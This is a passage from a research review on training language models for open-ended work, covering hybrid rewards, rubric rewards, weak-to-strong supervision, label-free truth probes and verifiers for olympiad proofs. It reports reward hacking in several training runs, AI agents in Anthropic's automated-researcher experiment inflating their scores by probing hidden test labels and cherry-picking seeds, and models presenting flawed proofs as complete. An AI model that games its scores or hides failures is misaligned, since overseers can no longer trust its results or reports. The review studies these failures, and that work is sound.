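A single judge model's scores could be unrepresentative, so Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the Qwen runs again. It gave much lower scores but ranked chat training first on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the mathematics run scored 8.9%, the web run with a verifier 11.4%, and the chat run 21.9%. The gap between mathematics and chat shrank from 31 points to 13, so its direction is more certain than its size.

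Chat training also made responses longer, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval compared with 434 to 440 for the verifier runs. Length and formatting explain only a little of the chat run's advantage. After adjustment for both, it still led the mathematics run on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8%.

Neither judge checked whether the responses were true. A reply to the request about Hong Kong could list hotels that have closed and still win if it is friendly and well organised. The reward model was also trained to predict preferences, so the chat training was much closer to the test than the mathematics training was. These benchmarks can show that a model has become more appealing to talk to, but someone has to check the facts or the argument to find out whether its long factual answers or its proofs contain fewer mistakes.

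### Correct answers that a program fails to recognise

Transfer can be uneven even when every answer is checkable. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), the same amount of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 points when the training problems involved tables, but by only 5.0 when they involved mathematics. In *SATQuest* (2025), gains from training on logic problems posed as mathematics carried over only weakly to logic problems posed as stories or in a standard file format.

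Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, studied answers that are short but hard to match to a reference answer, such as number pairs listed in a different order or a formula with renamed symbols. On 750 responses to such problems, the best rule-based program they tried accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model trained on math problems with checkable answers accepted 91.7% of the correct answers at its most lenient setting, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

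They then briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on its own correct solutions before training it on 2,000 easy-to-verify problems, 2,000 hard-to-verify problems, or 1,000 of each. The reward came from the program, the reward model or both. When they combined the two, every response the program accepted scored higher than every response it rejected, and the reward model ranked the responses within each group. This lets Qwen learn from a problem even when the program rejects every response to it.

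The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on two sets of hard-to-verify test problems. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 47.1%.

| Training problems | Program | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

Problems with easily verified answers were at least as good a preparation for the hard-to-verify tests as hard-to-verify problems were. With the combined reward, they were almost ten points better. (The paper's discussion gives 47.4% for the program-only run on hard-to-verify problems, but that is its average on the easily verified tests.)

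A reliable reward probably mattered more than a close match between training and test problems. But the two groups of problems may also have differed in difficulty. Tao and colleagues sampled solutions and classed a problem as hard to verify if the answer failed the program's check. Wrong answers also fail that check, so the group probably included problems that were harder for the model to solve. The advantage also depended on the model. OctoThinker-8B, which started much weaker, scored 32.6% with the combined reward after training on easy-to-verify problems and 34.6% after training on hard-to-verify ones.

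Using the reward model alone also led to reward hacking in one set of runs, on problems whose answers the program had the most trouble checking. During training on these hard-to-verify problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to almost zero. When the same reward model was used on easy-to-verify problems, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy settled at about 80%.

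The test problems in these experiments were "hard to verify" in a limited sense, because each had a reference answer and GPT-4o only had to decide whether two short answers were equivalent. The results are encouraging for questions whose one right answer can take many forms, but they provide little evidence about essays or proofs.

### Turning open-ended requests into choices

Another approach is to convert an open-ended task into a checkable one for training and then test the model on the original task. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, took about 20,000 requests from preference datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response. In training, the model saw both responses in random order and had to pick the preferred one, and a program checked its choice. At test time, the model wrote its own responses.

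Training on choices alone made the model's responses very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added 5% of a full set of open-ended prompts and scored the responses with a reward model. The table gives scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model already trained to reason before answering. The average covers seven benchmarks of conversation, writing and instruction following.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Average of seven |
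|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 55.6 | 32.7 |
| Reward model on about 20,000 general prompts | 28.8 | 69.5 | 37.5 |
| Choices, plus 5% of the general prompts | 39.4 | 75.7 | 40.8 |
| Choices, plus 5% of the prompts behind the choices | 25.1 | 68.5 | 35.6 |

The gains carried over to open-ended requests, but the multiple-choice questions don't account for all of them. The last two rows use the same multiple-choice questions and differ only in the small set of open-ended prompts. That difference changed the average by 5.2 points, more than the 3.3-point advantage over ordinary reward-model training. Zhang and colleagues report no run on the small set alone, so we don't know how much it would have achieved without the multiple-choice questions.

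The preference data alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since direct preference optimization on the same pairs of responses averaged only 33.8. Training the model to pick the better response helped more than training it to imitate that response, which fits the idea that learning to judge can improve writing. The effect was small in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model without built-in reasoning, where training on the choices beat reward-model training by 0.5 points on average but lost to it on AlpacaEval. The averages also mix different scales, and AlpacaEval and creative writing account for nearly three quarters of the 3.3-point advantage.

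*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate judge on pairs of texts with a known preference, then used it to reward a writing model. The writing model itself never trained on checkable tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether skill transfers from such tasks to open-ended writing.

### Turning hard problems into choices

The full *Cog-DRIFT* method of Chen and colleagues first presents each previously unsolved mathematics problem with four answer options, then with ten, then with a partly filled-in answer, and finally in free-answer form. A problem moves up a level when at least half of the model's sampled answers are right. Even when it is given options, the model must write out the answer rather than just a letter.

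On 192 other unsolved problems, presented without answer options, accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and to 8.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard free-answer problems also raised Qwen to 6.4%, so the conversion added about seven solved problems. Ordinary training left Llama at 0%. Results on other tests varied. Qwen's score rose from 46.9% to 51.7% on the 2024 edition of a competition exam but fell from 41.7% to 40.3% on the 2025 edition.

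The full method ends with free-answer problems, so its results alone can't show that practice on closed forms is enough. Chen and colleagues came closer with a simpler experiment, in which they fine-tuned Qwen on correct solutions to the converted problems. On 452 olympiad-level free-answer problems, the model solved 15.7% before training, 14.8% after training on four-option problems, and 16.2% after training on partly filled-in answers. Training on both raised this to 18.4%, and adding free-answer problems made no further difference.

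Using two formats also doubled the number of examples, but the extra data probably doesn't fully explain the gain, because combining free-answer problems with partly filled-in ones lowered the score to 12.6%. Variety in the closed formats seems to have helped, though the largest gain is only about twelve problems.

The experiment also shows how unreliable the labels on hard problems can be. Chen and colleagues began with 8,922 problems that the model had never solved and kept the 958 on which GPT-5.4 agreed with the answer key. Some of the discarded problems were probably too hard for GPT-5.4, but others referred to missing figures or had wrong answers in the key.

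Options can also make training worse. *FEVO* (2025) describes the opposite conversion, removing the options from multiple-choice finance questions because they had led to reward hacking. A model can earn a reward for the right letter without working out the answer. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the full answer, but a model can still eliminate implausible options. In both conversions, the free-answer questions still had checkable answers.

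### Checklists as rewards

For stories and advice, developers can replace one overall score with a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) describes a rubric as a set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can apply separately. A rubric divides an open-ended judgment into smaller, more closed ones, which raises the same doubt about whether doing well on the parts improves the whole.

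Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but story quality, as judged by GPT-5.2, stopped improving after a few hundred steps. Their alternative adds a new criterion every 100 steps, gives it half the weight, and compares stories with each other instead of scoring each separately. The judge during training is an unchanged copy of the original model.

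Training with the fixed rubric produced a win rate of 57.5% against the original model's stories, and training with the alternative produced 73.9%. Human readers preferred the alternative's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so the gain is unlikely to be only an artifact of using a model as the judge. The alternative's advantage was much smaller on another writing benchmark, where it scored 80.9 and the fixed rubric scored 80.3, up from 77.0 before training. The two methods differ in both the order of the criteria and the method of scoring, so these figures don't show which difference limited the reward hacking.

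## Experiments with weak, missing or misleading labels

The training methods described so far used correct answers or reward models built on human choices. For the hardest open-ended tasks, a developer may have only unreliable labels or none. Researchers simulate this situation by training models on tasks with known answers but hiding those answers from them. Most of these experiments ask a model to judge a statement or choose between two responses, so they test how well a model might evaluate open-ended work, not how well it writes it.

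### Learning from a weaker teacher

In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, the weaker teacher represents people who supervise a model that knows more than they do. Unlike easy-to-hard training, this approach trains the student on hard problems even though many of their labels are wrong, so the student may learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

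PGR = (Student − Teacher) / (Ceiling − Teacher)

All three terms are scores on the same test. Ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. PGR is 0% if the student does no better than its teacher and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge answers to science questions. The teacher was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9%, and the ceiling was 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 46%. With a better teacher, which was right 83.8% of the time, the student reached 88.1%, about ten points higher than before. PGR was almost unchanged at 45%, because the student recovered 4.3 of the remaining 9.6 points.

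PGR also measures improvement from the weak teacher's score, whereas the supervision gap recovered (SGR) measures it from the same model's score without labels. A strong model may beat its weak teacher before any training. Suppose the teacher scores 60, and the strong model scores 75 without labels, 78 after training on the teacher's labels and 90 after training on correct labels. PGR is 18/30, or 60%, but the weak labels added only 3 of the 15 points that correct labels would have added. On chess puzzles, some of the students that Burns and colleagues trained with very weak teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

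### Classification, chess and chat

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They fine-tuned small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned larger models on those labels. The table shows how much of the gap the larger models recovered.

| Task | What the model produces | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
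|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | A yes-or-no judgment | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | A prediction of which response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The chat task is the closest to open-ended work, because the model has to compare whole responses that can be good or bad in many ways. It also had the lowest recovery, and Burns and colleagues left the cause open. They suspect that the base models had already seen material like many of the language tasks during pretraining, which would make the results on those tasks too optimistic. They didn't use the chat evaluators to train a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward hacking the evaluators would have allowed.

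Each task benefited from a different training method. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained the student on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own prediction, with the prediction first rounded to true (1) or false (0). For example, the teacher might give a statement a 30% chance of being true while the student's prediction rounds to true. If the student's prediction has a weight of 0.75, the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

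That method depends on knowing how common each answer is. The researchers had balanced the datasets, so they could set the cut-off between true and false to put half of each batch on each side. They note that this is practical only when there are few possible answers, and an essay question has too many to list.

They trained a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. This raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on chat. For chat, first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred, raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points.

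Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned models with correct labels on chess puzzles that human players found easy, then tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Removing the labelling errors was not enough for transfer to the hardest puzzles, which agrees with the decline that Kordi and colleagues later found on exam questions.

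### Which mistakes a student copies

Theorems about weak labels do not guarantee a gain when the student can learn the teacher's systematic errors. Burns and colleagues created an extreme case by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. When the student was allowed to rely on its own judgment, PGR fell from about 80% to 4.6%. In a simpler experiment, they flipped correct labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels because it could not predict the errors.

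Human mistakes are probably easier for a language model to copy than a small model's mistakes. Language models learn from huge amounts of human text, so a model may be able to predict what a grader would wrongly believe about an essay. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their teacher models' errors, but they warn that this may not hold when the teachers are people.

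Developers can also try to remove the wrong labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels their teachers were most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, but not once about 70% to 80% were correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a label is correct. After this filtering, students matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct labels in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Lang and colleagues predict whether the student already knows the answer, and if so, replace the teacher's label with the student's answer. With GPT-2 as the teacher, this raised PGR on the science questions from 46% to 65%, but PGR reached only 15% on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They trained their predictor on another dataset with correct answers, so the approach reduces but doesn't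 eliminate the need for trusted labels.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer to open-ended generation, because its models write out their reasoning. It tests reinforcement learning with few examples, with errors in the reward, or with a substitute reward that needs no labels. In models that generalized, reward and test performance rose together for a long time. Models whose reward quickly stopped rising had memorised the training problems. The best predictor of success was whether a model's written steps supported its answers before reinforcement learning began. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning was necessary for generalization. These results suggest that weak rewards work best in a model that already reasons soundly. But the study builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and doesn't show what happens when people grade a proof or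 an essay badly.

### AI agents look for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum, computing resources and a score for each method they submitted. The score was the PGR on a chat preference test, in which the model had to pick the response that people preferred. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

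Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours, and computing and model costs came to about $18,000.

One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It gives more weight to the strong model's initial preference where the teacher seems unreliable. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again.

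The researchers then applied two methods developed on chat to judging whether mathematics solutions and programs were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. Wen and colleagues say the method failed there because it relied heavily on the student's initial judgments, which were much weaker on code.

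In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues say the trial used the method that had recovered 78%, although Anthropic's announcement calls that method the agents' most effective. They report no production trial of the method that reached 97%. They suspect they didn't draw out Sonnet's initial preferences well enough, because they asked it only for an immediate choice between two responses.

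The 97% is probably too high an estimate of performance on new data, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student's knowledge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence of a real improvement, because the agents had not developed the two methods on those tasks.

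The methods train the student without correct labels, but the agents needed correct labels to find the methods, because every PGR score depends on those labels. A developer could not give the agents this score for a task that nobody can grade, so the developer would have to find a method on gradable tasks and hope that it transfers. The production trial shows that it may not, even to another set of chat preferences.

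### Judging truth without labels for the task

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels for the target task, on base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Some used no labels at all, which is called unsupervised elicitation. An easy-to-hard method instead learned from correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and was then applied to much harder material.

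Some methods prompted the model for a verdict, in some cases after showing it examples that it had labelled itself. Others used linear probes, which read the model's internal activations. To train a probe, the researchers recorded the activations for two versions of each claim, one with "yes" added and one with "no". The easy-to-hard probe learned from the labelled number comparisons. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels and finds a direction in the activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores.

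Truth has this property, since a claim and its denial can't both be true, but so do other features. A probe that detects whether a claim agrees with a professor would also give the two versions opposite scores. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS requirement and found that such methods tend to pick out the most prominent feature.

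In every test, the model gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. The experiments therefore test it as a quick evaluator, of the kind that might screen proofs, reports or an agent's actions. An evaluator that reasons first might do better, and a model that judges badly without reasoning might still write good answers.

### When another feature stands out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and asked which was better. They then added a remark that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

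Features that occur naturally caused larger problems. The LIAR dataset labels political statements for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the verdicts of nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The exception was a group of methods that combined many probes.

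The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the tested methods followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. The exception was the prompt with examples that the model had labelled itself. The probe combinations that avoided the political error failed here, so neither remedy worked on both datasets.

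Long answers have many features that could mislead an evaluator in this way, such as a confident tone or agreement with the reader. An evaluator can't learn to ignore these features from number comparisons, which don't contain them.

### When nearly every example is of one kind

An evaluator that looks for rare failures may have almost no failures to learn from. CCS should do worse in this situation because the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from those of each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", to remove the effect of the added word. If every claim in the training set is true, every "yes" version is true and every "no" version is false, so subtracting the averages also removes the difference between true and false.

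On GSM8K, CCS did become much worse when all the training solutions were correct. By the same argument, it should also have failed when they were all incorrect, but it did as well as with a balanced set or better, so the explanation is incomplete.

Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of shell commands (typed instructions that operate a computer), some safe and some malicious. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence higher than a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it learned only from number comparisons.

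This is encouraging for easy-to-hard generalization, because comparing numbers has little in common with recognising an attack. But at 0.87, the probe still ranks a malicious sequence as safer than a safe one in 13% of pairs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved after balanced training. Scores were also low on balanced data. In a public summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers attribute this to misleading features such as length.

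### When a question has no factual answer

A useful evaluator's scores should also show uncertainty when it has no basis for a verdict. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value statements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The 70-billion-parameter model should have given correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and political statements scores in between.

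They measured this by the share of all variation in the scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. If both kinds of statements have the same average score, the share is

Var(maths) / (Var(maths) + Var(politics)).

Equal confidence on mathematics and political statements gives a share of 50%, and a good evaluator would come close to 100%. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%. If the average scores were equal, a share of 60% would mean that scores for mathematics spread only about 1.2 times as widely as those for political statements. Some of these methods still distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, with an AUROC above 0.8. One of them, the prompt with self-labelled examples, marked all the politically liberal statements as correct.

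The mixture is artificial, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some probes learned only to tell mathematics from politics. But essays and research reports also mix facts with value judgments and open questions, so a grader that assigns the same confidence to all of them would give misleading scores.

No method was reliable on all three challenges. Combining several probes, or combining easy labels with unsupervised training, helped in some tests but not consistently. The easy-to-hard probe did best on shell commands with the larger model but failed on political facts with the smaller one. The researchers ran the tests of misleading features only on the smaller model, so a larger one might have done better. They also didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't show whether the agents' methods would have the same weaknesses.

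### Why nobody might notice

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct labels. A developer who uses such an evaluator on work that nobody can grade would see only its verdicts, and checking it on easier work may not reveal the problem. For example, an evaluator might favour answers that cite an authority. If such answers are right 98% of the time on easy questions but 60% of the time on hard ones, the evaluator would look excellent on the easy questions, and the developer would have no sign that it is less reliable on the hard ones.

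Testing for consistency has the same weakness, because an evaluator can follow political leaning as consistently as truth. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, since most methods made the same mistake on the political statements. Human graders may also approve wrong verdicts if they share the error.

Even the label-free probes in these experiments depended partly on correct labels. CCS finds a direction in the activations but doesn't identify which end means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better against the correct labels, which would be impossible on a task without correct labels.

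They recommend testing new methods on datasets that deliberately include such difficulties. Failing these tests is a good reason to distrust a method, but a method that passes could still fail on real work because of a difficulty that nobody thought to include.

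## Expert grading of proofs behind correct answers

Mathematicians can grade most competition proofs reliably, although this takes far longer than checking a final answer against a key. Researchers have used their grades to test whether models that get the right answer also write valid proofs, and to train evaluators that need no answer key. In 2025, two models with similar final-answer accuracy could differ widely in how often their proofs were valid. Evaluators trained on graded proofs have since helped models reach gold-medal scores at mathematical olympiads, but automatic graders still accept many flawed proofs.

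### A right answer from a wrong argument

Suppose a model has to find the smallest value of x² + y² when x and y are non-negative numbers that add up to 2. Its proof might be that x and y are interchangeable, so the smallest value must occur where they are equal, at x = y = 1. This gives the correct answer, 2. But the argument is invalid, because it would also give 2 as the largest value, which is 4, at x = 2 and y = 0. A valid proof is to write x = 1 + t and y = 1 − t, so that x² + y² = 2 + 2t², which is at least 2.

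If the training reward depends only on the final answer, the model learns the symmetry argument as readily as the proof, and may use that argument on a harder problem where it fails.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) reproduces a flawed proof by DeepSeek's R1 model that a certain sum is at least 2. The model correctly showed that the sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another sum, and that S is at least 3. The conclusion doesn't follow, because 3 − S/3 shrinks as S grows. If S is 6, for example, the model has shown only that the first sum is at least 1. The conclusion happens to be true, so only someone who reads the argument will notice the mistake.

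### The Open Proof Corpus

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, and a proof with small errors could pass if it would have earned at least 5 of 7 points in a competition. About 43% of the proofs passed.

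Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p and their grading mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which makes p about 5%. The true rate of grading mistakes is higher if judges tend to overlook the same errors in a proof, which is plausible because most disagreements arose when one judge had missed an error.

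Dekoninck and colleagues compared answers with proofs on 112 problems from four 2025 competitions that normally mark only the final answer. They kept solutions with the right answer, asking a model to try again when its answer was wrong, and the judges then checked the reasoning in 438 of these solutions. The researchers used these grades and each model's final-answer accuracy to estimate how often the model would produce both a right answer and a valid proof.

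Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30% when they had to give a valid proof, although the two had similar final-answer accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues also report that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a valid proof. These figures are consistent if the 59.5% is a share of all o3's answers, including wrong ones. Its final-answer accuracy would then have been about 85% if "almost 30%" is a share of its score, or about 89% if it is in percentage points. Either way, roughly a third of its right answers lacked a valid proof.

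Both measurements use the same problems, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. The gap shows that final-answer accuracy did not predict how well these models wrote proofs, but we can't tell from it which kind of training caused the difference between the models.

The flawed proofs often looked complete. Asked to prove a result about every acute triangle, Grok 3 Mini checked the equilateral case and a numerical example, and attributed the discrepancies to rounding. When it seemed unable to continue, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, many of them unrelated to geometry. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those were from o3.

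### Scores of newer models

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 60 problems that require a proof. The proof problems, called IMO-ProofBench, are split into a basic and an advanced half, and experts graded each proof from 0 to 7 points. The table shows the percentage of short answers that were correct and the percentage of points earned for proofs.

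| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |

The short-answer and proof scores come from different problems, so the drop from one column to another may reflect a difference in difficulty as well as format. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why R1 and o3 scored nearly the same on short answers while o3 earned almost twice as many points on basic proofs.

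These models are now old, and proof scores have risen quickly. By March 2026, Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, had scored 91.9% on the advanced proofs, according to the leaderboard figures in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The gap between answers and reasoning may also be closing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier finding of a gap of about 16 percentage points, but reports that the gap shrinks for the largest and best models.

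Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems at the 2026 IMO, which were newer than any tested model's training data. For this result, the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave a proof 7 points if it was complete and none if an essential step was unproved. A model other than the proof's writer graded each attempt, and three past medallists reviewed the grading. None of the other models solved Problem 3 in a combined 18 runs.

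University mathematics looks harder. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the qualifying-exam problems. The researchers had removed problems that models consistently solved, which lowers the scores, and they did not test Claude Fable 5.

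### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns from graded proofs

If a problem has no final answer, developers need another source of reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists a proof's faults and scores it without using a reference solution.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model write and repeatedly revise its proofs. Experts then scored a sample, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error or gap. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s| if it used the required format, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the verifier's.

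Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the correct score of 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the fault. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the proof's score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an analysis rated 0 would now earn no reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores, although the ratings came from the meta-verifier itself.

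The verifier then rewarded a proof generator. The generator wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score).

The assessment score depends on how close the generator's score for its own proof is to the verifier's score, and on whether the faults the generator lists are real. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. A fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if the generator describes the faults accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is complete. The scoring therefore rewards the generator for finding and repairing faults before it finishes.

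As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the fault several times, and the analysis counts only if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof receives that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, it receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

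Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier sometimes detects a fault. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of finding the fault, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 will find it. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of fault, every proof flawed in that way receives a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept such proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, and in the last two rounds of training these labels replaced human ones entirely.

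For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the top-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and earned 73.8% of the points at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. On IMO-ProofBench, it scored 99.0% on basic proofs and 61.9% on advanced ones.

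### Is this easy-to-hard supervision?

Shao and colleagues only partly test generalization from easy to hard supervision. The experts graded proofs of olympiad problems, and most of the tests were also olympiads, so the labels were not restricted to easy problems. The automatic labelling most resembles easy-to-hard generalization, because the verifier learns from faults that experts found and then labels proofs whose faults are harder to find. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on expert grades for those harder proofs, so we can't calculate how much of the possible gain the automatic labels achieved.

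The DeepSeekMath-V2 experiment shows that an evaluator can improve open-ended work without an answer key. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on easier competition problems, the evaluator and the hard questions together added only two correct answers on hard problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a much stronger model and expert grades for whole proofs, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

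Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) came closer to an easy-to-hard design in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They trained one version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra by reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems that the original model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which excluded every problem it had failed all four times. Another model had judged those attempts. The reward largely followed DeepSeekMath-V2 but omitted the generator's assessment of its own proof.

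Moshkov and colleagues entered their full system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for gold. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, which are usually the hardest. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models both estimated a total of about 32 points. The two extra points came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the evaluators probably share a blind spot.

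The system worked on problems up to medium olympiad difficulty, and its evaluators overrated the proofs that failed. However, it used a version of Nemotron fine-tuned on a stronger model's proofs of difficult problems, so its success can't be credited only to training on problems of moderate difficulty.

### How often automatic graders are wrong

By 2025, models were already close to human graders at judging ordinary competition proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, nearly as often as two human judges agreed with each other. Most of the models that had written proofs in this test were least accurate when judging their own.

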